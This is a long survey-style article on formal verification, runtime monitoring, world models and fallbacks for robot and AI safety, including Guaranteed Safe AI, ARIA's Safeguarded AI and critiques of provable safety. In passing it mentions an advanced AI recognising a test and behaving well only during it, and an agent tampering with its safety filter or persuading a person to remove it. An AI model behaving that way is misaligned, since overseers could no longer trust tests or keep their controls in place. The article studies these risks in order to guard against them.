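One run is little evidence, and the conditions were favorable. A motion-capture system tracked every object, and a person reported through a keyboard whether the cup was full. The revision is also very narrow, because it only allows the stone to repeat the same move while everything else is exactly as it was. Almost any other move would break the assumption again.

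Meng and Kress-Gazit describe two cases that their system cannot handle because a new plan would not help. In one, the robot's motors do not carry out its skills reliably. In the other, the violation has already made the situation unsafe, for example because an obstacle has entered the aisle where the robot is.

### How much time does the agent have?

A search of 98 seconds is acceptable only if the robot can safely wait that long. In general, a monitor prevents harm only if

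time to detect + time to respond ≤ time from the violation to the harm

Computing the check rarely takes long, as the cruise-control monitor showed. Measuring the world and changing the agent's motion usually take much longer.

The ground robot from the second view drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and assumes that obstacles move at no more than 1 m/s. If an obstacle heading straight for it suddenly speeds up to 2 m/s, the monitor needs 0.2 seconds of readings to confirm the new speed, and the robot keeps driving at 2 m/s in the meantime. Braking then takes 1 second, so detection and response take 1.2 seconds in total.

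Without a monitor, the robot checks its distance to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds and brakes only when that distance is less than the 2.4575 meters its original safety condition requires.

| Gap when the obstacle speeds up | Time until contact, with the monitor | Robot's speed at contact, with the monitor | Robot's speed at contact, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 0.86 s | 0.68 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
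| 3.8 m | 1.20 s | 0 | 0.68 m/s |
| 4.5 m | 1.55 s | 0 | 0.76 m/s |

From 3.8 meters or more, the monitor lets the robot stop before contact, which is all that passive safety requires. From 3 meters, the monitor correctly reports the violation but changes nothing, because the robot would have started braking then anyway.

The robot needs a gap of 3 + 4r meters, where r is the detection time in seconds. The robot and the obstacle approach each other at 4 m/s until the robot reacts, and they together cover another 3 meters while it brakes. Each extra tenth of a second of detection time adds 40 centimeters to the gap needed.

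To be protected whenever an obstacle suddenly changes speed, the robot would have to stay 3.8 meters from every obstacle at all times. If the engineer had assumed from the start that obstacles move at 2 m/s, the robot would need slightly less room, 3.6 meters, before accelerating. A monitor can therefore handle obstacles that are already moving faster than assumed when they come into view at a distance, but the robot still needs a cautious assumption for obstacles nearby.

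Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, found a similar pattern in simulation. They assumed that obstacles moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and their robot braked when its monitor detected a faster one within a certain radius. Choosing a suitable radius for each obstacle speed reduced the number of collisions, but the robot still collided when the radius was too small or the obstacle too fast.

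### Violations that the sensors miss

Extra time does not help if the monitor never receives the evidence. Like the cruise-control monitor, the GoPiGo3's monitors depend on the agent's own sensors. The laser typically detects about 94% of obstacles, and when it misses one, the controller monitor and the model monitor both accept the false distance. Bohrer and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof that sensor readings match the real world. Adding a different kind of sensor could expose some of these errors, but not those that both sensors share. If the model has no variable for an object, no condition in the monitor refers to it.

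Sensors can also supply incomplete information. Monitors usually follow the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) shows how this can mislead a monitor. In its example, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste, and the monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain. An ordinary monitor checking that no barrel has a cut will treat a cut barrel as intact if it receives no definite report of the cut.

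Ferrando and Malvone instead record separately that a fact is true or that it is false, and record neither when the monitor cannot determine which. Their monitor can then report that a property is undefined, or that it can never confirm the property but might still detect a violation. They prove that whenever this monitor returns "true" or "false", a monitor with complete information would return the same answer.

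The designer still has to decide what the agent does when the answer is unknown. Bohrer and colleagues treat an unknown result as a failure. This is cautious and works well when only rounding causes the uncertainty, but a rover that did the same would raise an alarm at every rust stain.

### Assumptions that never visibly fail

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor cannot detect the failure of some assumptions. Ferrando and Malvone use a standard definition in which a monitor's verdict is "true" if the property will hold however the run continues, "false" if it will be violated however the run continues, and "unknown" otherwise. Monitorability is the question of whether observation can ever produce a definite verdict.

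The definition treats common kinds of assumption differently:

- "The driver never presses both pedals" becomes false the first time the driver does so. No finite run can make it true, because the driver might do it later.
- "The door eventually opens" becomes true when the door opens. It never becomes false, because no finite wait can refute it.
- "The door opens again and again, forever" never becomes true or false.

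The last kind is the □♢p condition of GR(1) specifications. If the door has jammed, a robot whose plan depends on such an assumption may wait forever without its monitor reporting a failure. Meng and Kress-Gazit's system monitors only safety assumptions, so it would not detect this failure either.

The usual remedy is to add a deadline to the assumption. "The door opens within 30 seconds of a request" is false as soon as 30 seconds pass without the door opening, so the robot can try another route. But the assumption with a deadline is stronger than the original. If the door opens after 40 seconds, the monitor reports a violation even though the original assumption held and the plan would have worked. The designer can reduce this risk by setting a longer deadline, but the robot will then wait longer at broken doors.

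### When the fallback fails for the same reason

A fallback also depends on assumptions about the world. The GoPiGo3's fallback is to set its speed to zero, which happens instantly in the model. The real robot needs about 2.5 centimeters to stop from top speed, so Bohrer and colleagues allow for this in the measured distance. They also point out that avoiding collisions depends on working brakes.

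This is most dangerous when one event breaks both the original assumption and one the fallback depends on. Suppose the ground robot enters a wet area where it can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2. From 2 m/s, it needs 2 meters to stop instead of 1. A monitor that compares the robot's motion with the model can detect the problem, but only once the robot is braking and slowing down less than expected. The fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing. Likewise, closing the inlet valve won't work as a fallback if the tank is overfilling because that valve is stuck open.

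The backup controller in a Simplex arrangement may also need an environment model. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a design by Phan and others that guarantees a robot with a limited field of view will not collide with anything if the obstacles are stationary. A moving obstacle would invalidate that guarantee whichever controller was in charge.

A fallback is therefore most useful when its safety depends on far fewer assumptions about the environment than the behavior it replaces. Stopping works well for a slow warehouse robot if its brakes work and people can walk around it. It is less suitable for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, where the drivers behind must also react in time. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be another way of flying, and proving that fallback safe requires a model of the surrounding air and traffic.

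## Fifth view: build an explicit world model and state its uncertainty

If even a fallback needs a model of its surroundings, engineers could put more work into the model itself. Supporters of the fifth view want to describe everything the agent may affect, record how uncertain that description is, and calculate how likely the agent is to do harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious version of this idea. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Sanjit Seshia, who proposed introspective environment modeling.

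The proposal has three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs. A safety specification, written in the world model's terms, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

One example is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. Without the world model, a verifier could check only the system's answers, for example that it never approves a sequence on a fixed list of banned sequences. It could not check whether an approved sequence might make anyone ill.

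### The case for a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. If a driverless car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably low, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers, for example, may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. An advanced AI system might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. They compare AI with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

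Every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. Writing these beliefs down in an explicit world model lets others, including regulators, challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets a requirement, then presumably nobody can ensure by other means that it does.

The approach also doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system, because the verifier can check the system's outputs no matter how developers trained it. The world model may be much simpler than the system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

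The paper responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. It adds that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model, though a single plan can succeed with far less predictability than a guarantee requires.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Each level calls for different evidence.

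| Level | World model | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions | Tests under the same conditions as real use |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Comparisons of its predictions with real outcomes, including rare and dangerous ones |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many cause-and-effect models and gives each a probability | The same comparisons, plus checks that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
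| 3 | One or more cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | The audit, plus data that support each mechanism and probability |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The proof, plus measurements of the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A proof alone |

The measurements at level 4 are essential because, even with a perfect theory of physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic to people without facts about human cells. Level 5 needs no facts about the world, but few useful requirements can reach it. The first view's proofs over every possible input come close to level 5.

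One system can combine several levels, with a stronger model of its hardware than of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviors without assigning them probabilities and having the verifier check them all.

The ranking is not entirely consistent. The paper places models that engineers build by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, but its definitions put such a model at level 3 unless someone has proved that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws.

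### A bound instead of a yes or no

A yes-or-no proof shows that no run of the model breaks the requirement, while a bound shows that the chance of breaking it is at most some number, such as 0.1%. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a yes-or-no proof as a bound of zero. They also rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check) and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Ordinary testing and automated searches for failures fall between levels 1 and 5.

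The ground robot from the second view needs 2.4575 meters of clearance before it accelerates if the floor has good grip, but 4.61 meters if braking power may drop by half. For a yes-or-no proof, the engineer must either require 4.61 meters everywhere or assume good grip. With a bound on the probability of a collision, the engineer can keep the shorter distance and calculate the risk. If the chance that the robot has to brake for an obstacle on a slippery patch is at most one in a million per hour, the chance of a collision over 1,000 hours is at most 0.1%. A regulator can compare that figure with the risk that society accepts.

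However, the bound requires accurate probabilities. An over-approximation used for a yes-or-no proof only has to include every real behavior, but a model used for a bound must also not underestimate how often dangerous behaviors occur. If the roof starts to leak and slippery braking becomes 100 times as likely, the bound rises to 10%, even though the model already included slippery floors.

### Which model is right?

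The chance of meeting a slippery patch is uncertainty inside a model. If the engineer doesn't know whether the roof leaks, that is uncertainty about which model is right. Either kind can be Bayesian, if people can assign probabilities to the possibilities, or Knightian, if they can't. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution expresses Bayesian uncertainty, and a set with more than one also expresses Knightian uncertainty.

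Suppose the robot's engineers have a dry-floor model with a bound of 0.1% and a leaky-roof model with a bound of 10%.

| What the engineers believe | Bound on the chance of a collision in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| The dry-floor model is right | 0.1% |
| The dry-floor model is 98% likely and the leaky-roof model 2% | 0.3% |
| Either model may be right, and nobody can say how likely each is | 10% |
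| The dry-floor model is 98% likely, and there is a 2% chance of something nobody has modeled | 2.1% |

In the second row, two-thirds of the risk comes from the model the engineers consider unlikely. In the last row, nothing limits the harm if the dry-floor model is wrong, so we have to assume a collision in that case. The total risk is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model. A proof that cut the dry-floor risk to zero would lower the total only to 2%, whereas halving the doubt would lower it to 1.1%. No verifier can calculate the 2% chance that the model is wrong, because it is a judgment about what the model leaves out.

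Uncertainty about the model also accumulates with each step of a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a plan with n steps, where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, assuming it has been right until then. If a proof shows that the plan is safe in the model, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

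To reach 99.9% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. Establishing that by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three million correct predictions in a row under the conditions of real use. Shorter plans can tolerate a larger ε, so they need fewer test predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. They would also add a monitor and a fallback, as in the fourth view.

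*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that when engineers replace a detailed model with a simpler one, they can measure the difference and make the requirement stricter to compensate. The ground robot's extra distance compensates for measurement error in the same way. However, the stricter requirement accounts only for the difference between the two models, not for the difference between the detailed model and the real world.

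### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple originally directed. When it began in 2024, the program aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

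In November 2025, ARIA stopped a competition that would have given a non-profit £18 million for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the money would have paid for now seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tooling, meaning open-source languages and software for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

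ARIA then dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software interacts with physical or operational processes, and put cybersecurity first. The program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains why. ARIA had wanted these applications to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than general-purpose chat. That plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but rapid progress had proved this false.

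Ammann gives a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. Dalrymple had also pointed out that information technology work produces results sooner, which matters if AI changes society quickly.

None of these reasons is that physical modeling failed. The applications projects that ARIA had already funded, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end, and Ammann keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later aims. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams that are still developing world-model languages that are meant to represent different sources of uncertainty and soundly over-approximate many kinds of system. But because of the change, the program will probably produce less evidence about whether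 guarantees of this kind work for physical systems.

The evidence for software is better. In an earlier program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In the current call for proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and to state their assumptions about attackers clearly. A separate team will then attack each verified system.

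Ammann expects AI to prove things much faster and about much larger systems. Trust will then depend increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. The robot example supports this view, since a better proof could remove at most 0.1 of the 2.1 percentage points. The program therefore also funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

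### Learned models that a verifier can analyze

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called quantitative guarantees promising but concluded that existing methods could not provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Researchers have since analyzed learned world models, but only for much smaller systems.

Some of these models replace a camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues left the camera out of their taxiing proof, but in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small neural network to generate the images. Its inputs are the physical state, which determines the geometry of the scene, and a few conditions, such as lighting, that can each vary within a fixed range. A verifier can then calculate limits on the possible images under those conditions,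 the controller's responses to them, and where the vehicle can go next.

They tested the method on emergency braking with color images, a task for which nobody had reported verification results. For more than 80% of the state space, it either proved a region safe or found an unsafe run that started there, and it left the rest undecided. The network learned from simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to a real system only as far as the model is faithful. On test images, the network was more accurate than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters, but this does not limit its error on other images. The conditions that the verifier varies also do not include a mattress on the road.

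In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) likewise warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

A simpler model generates exactly one image for each physical state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng and Wang, 2025) uses such a model to study a controller that balances a pole on a cart. It reduced the share of undecided starting states from 21.88% to 8.18%. The proof does not cover changes in lighting, because the model does not include them.

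Language models can also write a world model as ordinary code. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept such a program if it runs correctly and never breaks declared conditions in tests. They tried this on three small worlds whose true rules they had written, including a software team's backlog and a medical waiting line. The accepted programs predicted all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted one step at a time completed none.

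A program can pass the check and still have wrong rules. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, all of them passed, although none handled every case correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to worlds whose rules someone can write down.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a world model that tracks where its predictions are reliable. Suppose a delivery robot has learned the main corridor of a warehouse and considers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. A verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

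Parts of this proposal already exist. Researchers have learned world models with a measurable error and proved theorems about safe policy improvement, in which an agent keeps every model that fits its data and changes its behavior only if the change is an improvement under all of them. But Delgrange notes that current error estimates often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and that the version for large neural networks still lacks a practical algorithm that plans with the world model. Updating the error estimates as the agent learns is still only a proposal, as is having a language model and a verifier write new world models in unfamiliar places. Requiring every plausible model to agree is cautious, but it still depends on which models the agent considers. If none of them includes forklifts, they may all predict that the shortcut is safe.

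## Sixth view: no model can be shown to cover an open world

Supporters of the sixth view think that problems like the missing forklifts have no general solution. Things that nobody has listed can always turn up in an open world, so no one can show that a model covers everything that matters. Some sceptics claim that proofs based on such models are worthless, while others make the weaker claim that the proofs depend on a model that may be wrong.

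### Can anyone prove something about a machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that the phrase "program verification" conflates algorithms with running programs. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure. A program running on a computer is a physical process, which people can know about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility".

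Fetzer was criticizing the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found by deduction from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that he had left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the phrase could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right that the deduction is impossible if it means the surroundings. If it means a model, the deduction is possible, but its usefulness depends on how well the model fits reality.

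In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten verification researchers protested that Fetzer had attacked a "straw man", because their field did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that this was true only if Hoare's position was a straw man. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he had meant that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

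Other critics accepted the gap but thought it was small. Bevier, Smith and Young, as Barwise reports, argued that a physical logic gate is close enough to the mathematical function it computes that Fetzer's objection does not matter. They saw verification as a science that makes highly accurate predictions.

Ladkin (2019) gives a shorter refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. If a specification is true whatever happens, every running program provably meets it. This refutes the claim that no one can prove that a running program meets its specification, but the proof is vacuous, like those that verification tools warn about. A proof for a specification that rules out some physical behavior needs a premise about the machine.

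Barwise thought such premises are usually well founded for computers, because people build computers and understand them. He was much less confident about the surroundings and the users, and called modeling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, makes a similar distinction using the example of a program that clears aircraft to land. Mathematicians can prove from the program's text that it gives the right instructions for the messages it receives. Whether the aircraft land safely also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots and the absence of any plane that isn't using the system. McCarthy thought this second question could be mathematical too, but only within a theory of how pilots and airplanes behave.

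### Does safety require a complete model of the world?

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) argues that no adequate theory of this kind exists for a general-purpose agent. Engineers can write rules for an agent's actions, but people care about the consequences, and working out which actions have acceptable ones requires a model of the world. Physics and chemistry are incomplete. Even where the laws are known, chaos limits prediction, and some problems, such as the motion of three bodies under gravity, have no general exact solution. An agent that deals with people would also need models from psychology and sociology, which are much less successful. Jilk concludes that validating the rules would require a "complete and analytic" model of the physical world.

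Jilk also criticizes the first view, in which Dennis and colleagues verify only an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent has the rule "never kill a human". Any list of the ways of killing will be incomplete, and if the designer instead forbids the agent to cause a death, someone has to define "cause". Proving that the agent intends to obey the rule solves neither problem.

However, many safety proofs need only a bound on what may happen, not a complete model. The proof for the ground robot in the second view assumes only a maximum speed for obstacles and doesn't predict where they will go. Chaos also matters less over short periods. If errors in a motion prediction double every second, an error of 1 millimeter grows to 4 millimeters in two seconds and to about a meter in ten. A robot that can stop within two seconds can allow for the 4 millimeters, but a ten-second plan that depends on the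 prediction may fail. Jilk's argument is therefore strong against long-range guarantees for general agents but weak against short-range bounds for simple ones. Jilk accepts that verification can be useful in narrow, regulated domains.

### Missing rules and missing data

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Both criticize the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues and a more sweeping one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, under which DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

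Dickson argued in 2024 that such proofs require both complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology and detailed data about the starting conditions, and that nobody has either. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm someone, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at the same level of detail. Even with a proof, a buyer would need to check that the actual machine matched the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

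Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson wrongly attributes a promise of zero failures to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications may include a probability of harm. The correction is fair, although Tegmark and Omohundro do write about making sure that an AI never lies or escapes. But bounding the probability that a DNA sequence is harmful would still require the missing biological rules or data.

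Omohundro first replies to Dickson that engineers can design both software and physical systems to be provably safe, so they do not have to verify whatever systems they happen to find.

His second reply is that the fundamental laws are already known. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. These theories hold up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Each branch of engineering also has formal models and design rules based on this physics and on experiments. Researchers are translating some of them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD by 2026, and it has since passed that level. But Dickson's objection was mainly about models and data, which a better theorem prover doesn't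 provide.

### From known laws to a street

The fundamental laws alone don't give the ground robot a usable limit on how fast obstacles can move. The only limit they set is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. If an engineer used this value in the robot's safety condition, the assumption would be true, but the robot would need about 45,000 kilometers of clear space before it could start moving, which is more than the distance around the Earth. A practical limit, such as 2 meters per second, comes from observing the people and carts in a particular building, and someone who runs will exceed it. Omohundro is right that the laws are known, but a model of a street also needs facts about that street, such as how slippery it is.

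Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof from a given set of axioms only for properties that hold in every structure satisfying those axioms. Some supporters of provable safety overstate the theorem when they say it means that every safety property that really holds has a proof. To apply it to a street, someone first has to write axioms that describe the street, and those axioms may omit something relevant, such as a forklift.

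Omohundro's first reply is stronger because designers can often simplify the environment instead of describing it, although they can't do this for a city street. A laboratory, for example, can put a robot arm in a cage and cut the power whenever the door opens. A proof that the arm cannot hit anyone then depends on a few assumptions that a technician can test, such as that the cage is empty when the door closes and that the switch works.

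The cage doesn't contain the effects of what the laboratory makes, either. A DNA synthesizer can work as designed and still produce something dangerous, because the danger depends on what the product does to human bodies outside the laboratory. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the proof that Tegmark and Omohundro seek with "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

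### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, also objects, more generally, that a world model only moves the problem of safety, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

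Moving a problem into the world model helps if the problem is easier to examine there. The proof for the ground robot replaces the question "Will it hit anything?" with questions about braking power, reaction time and the speed of obstacles, all of which engineers can measure. The move helps little with the DNA synthesizer, because determining whether a molecule will harm people is as hard inside the model as outside it. A list of threats can omit the forklift just as a world model can, but people are unlikely to mistake the list for a guarantee.

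A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* goes further and calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound over-approximations are feasible. The commenter approves of runtime monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but in the fourth view the guarantee depends on conditions that the monitor checks.

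### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several papers present limits on verification as mathematical theorems. Many of these results rest on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Jilk uses this to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will always follow a given set of rules. The proof assumes that the agent can always follow the rules but could also break them.

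Jilk notes that people may still be able to prove that a particular agent follows the rules. Likewise, in the second view, people verified particular robots despite undecidability. A theorem about all possible agents need not apply to one designed to be verified.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers AI systems that can run any program and rewrite themselves. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether it is safe. He also proves that, for certain kinds of rewriting, no algorithm can always determine whether the next rewrite will preserve the system's safety status. He accepts that an exhaustive search can check any one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. But he concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what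 it computes.

A simple design contradicts this conclusion. Suppose all of an agent's commands pass through a filter that blocks speeds above 2 meters per second, and no rewrite can alter the filter. The agent can rewrite everything else indefinitely, and every version will obey the limit. The theorem does not cover this design because it assumes that rewriting turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Jilk proposes a similar filter and warns that the agent must not tamper with it. The theorem does not address whether the agent could persuade a person to remove the filter, which is a question about the world.

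Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, treats an input, an output and a safety rule together as one case, whose complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan shows that if a verifier proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then for any large enough n, the verifier can never prove that a case both obeys the rule and has complexity greater than n. If it could, a program of length at most n could search for the first such proof and print the case, so the case's complexity would not be greater than n.

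Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the obstacle is to proving that a case is complex, not that it is safe. Suppose a rule limits a car to 30 kilometers per hour, the input is an image of a million random bits, and the output is "20 kilometers per hour". The case is extremely complex, but the verifier can prove that it obeys the rule by comparing 20 with 30.

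Both papers concern the difficulty of proof, not whether a model fits the world. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) includes a result of the same kind, that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Young also argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is incomplete. This is closer to the sceptics' concern, but it is about the gap between a specification and what people mean by the concept. Young proposes safety limits that hardware enforces whatever the software does, but these would still depend on the hardware working.

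The sceptics' best argument does not depend on these theorems. Proving that a model includes every behavior that can really occur requires a premise about what can really occur. That premise has to come from observation, and no finite set of observations can rule out something nobody has seen yet.

### Worthless or conditional?

This argument supports the weak claim, that proofs are conditional, and few of the critics go further. *Letter to the Editor* (1979) is an exception, citing ten years of work on statistical and econometric software without one remembered case in which a correctness proof would have been useful. It supported De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had argued that proofs about programs are too long and boring for other people to check, but computers can now check such proofs. The strong claim is also hard to reconcile with the ACAS X study, which found dangerous advice in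 a real system even though it unrealistically assumed that the other aircraft flies straight.

Fetzer, Jilk, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds all hold the weak claim. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but objects to exaggerated claims about it in papers, and Dickson recommends verifying the code of AI systems that may run power plants and water treatment. Barwise and McCarthy, who rejected Fetzer's pessimism, also treat verification as applied mathematics, whose conclusions depend on how well the model fits. The two sides mainly disagree about how often the conditions will hold and whether to call the result a guarantee.

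Dickson's example of Mars landings gives a rough idea of how much a conditional proof can help. Engineers used a formal tool to check the digital design of the Perseverance lander's navigation system under every permitted input, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

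## Where assumptions have failed in practice

If a proof depends on assumptions, verified systems should fail mainly where an assumption is false, and rarely because of a mistake in the proved part. The best evidence comes from software, because engineers have proved some working programs correct and others have then tried hard to break them.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers so that a service can survive if one crashes. The computers must keep their data consistent even when the network loses messages, and the protocols for this are notoriously hard to program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers. Chapar stores data under a looser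 rule called causal consistency, under which nobody may see an effect before its cause.

The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and by running it while a test program introduced network and disk faults that can occur in practice.

| Location | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk | 11 | 5 involved communication, 3 disk operations and 3 limits on memory or message size |
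| Specification | 2 | a faulty program could have passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | two could report unverified programs as verified, and one stopped the prover from running |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, although the search lasted more than eight months and specifically included them.

One of Chapar's bugs arose because the algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Suppose Alice stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. If the network now delivers Alice's first message again, the server applies it again, because it checks only that the updates that should come before it have arrived. Carol can then read Bob's reply and find "NA" where the request should be.

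A bug in Verdi affected a function generated automatically from verified code. The leading server uses this function to list the entries that another server missed while offline. The function calls itself once per entry, so if the other server is more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader runs out of stack memory and crashes. The same thing could then happen to each new leader. The proof covers what the function returns but not how much memory it uses.

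IronFleet's specification did not require servers to recognize duplicate requests. Clients resend a request when they get no answer, so a server that doesn't recognize duplicates may carry out the same request twice. IronFleet's code did recognize them, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature.

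The most far-reaching bug was in IronFleet's build tool. If the theorem prover crashed, the tool read only the first part of the report, which listed no errors, and marked the program as verified, even if the program asserted "false".

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But they offer a plausible reason why the verified protocols did better. A mistake in a verified protocol survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

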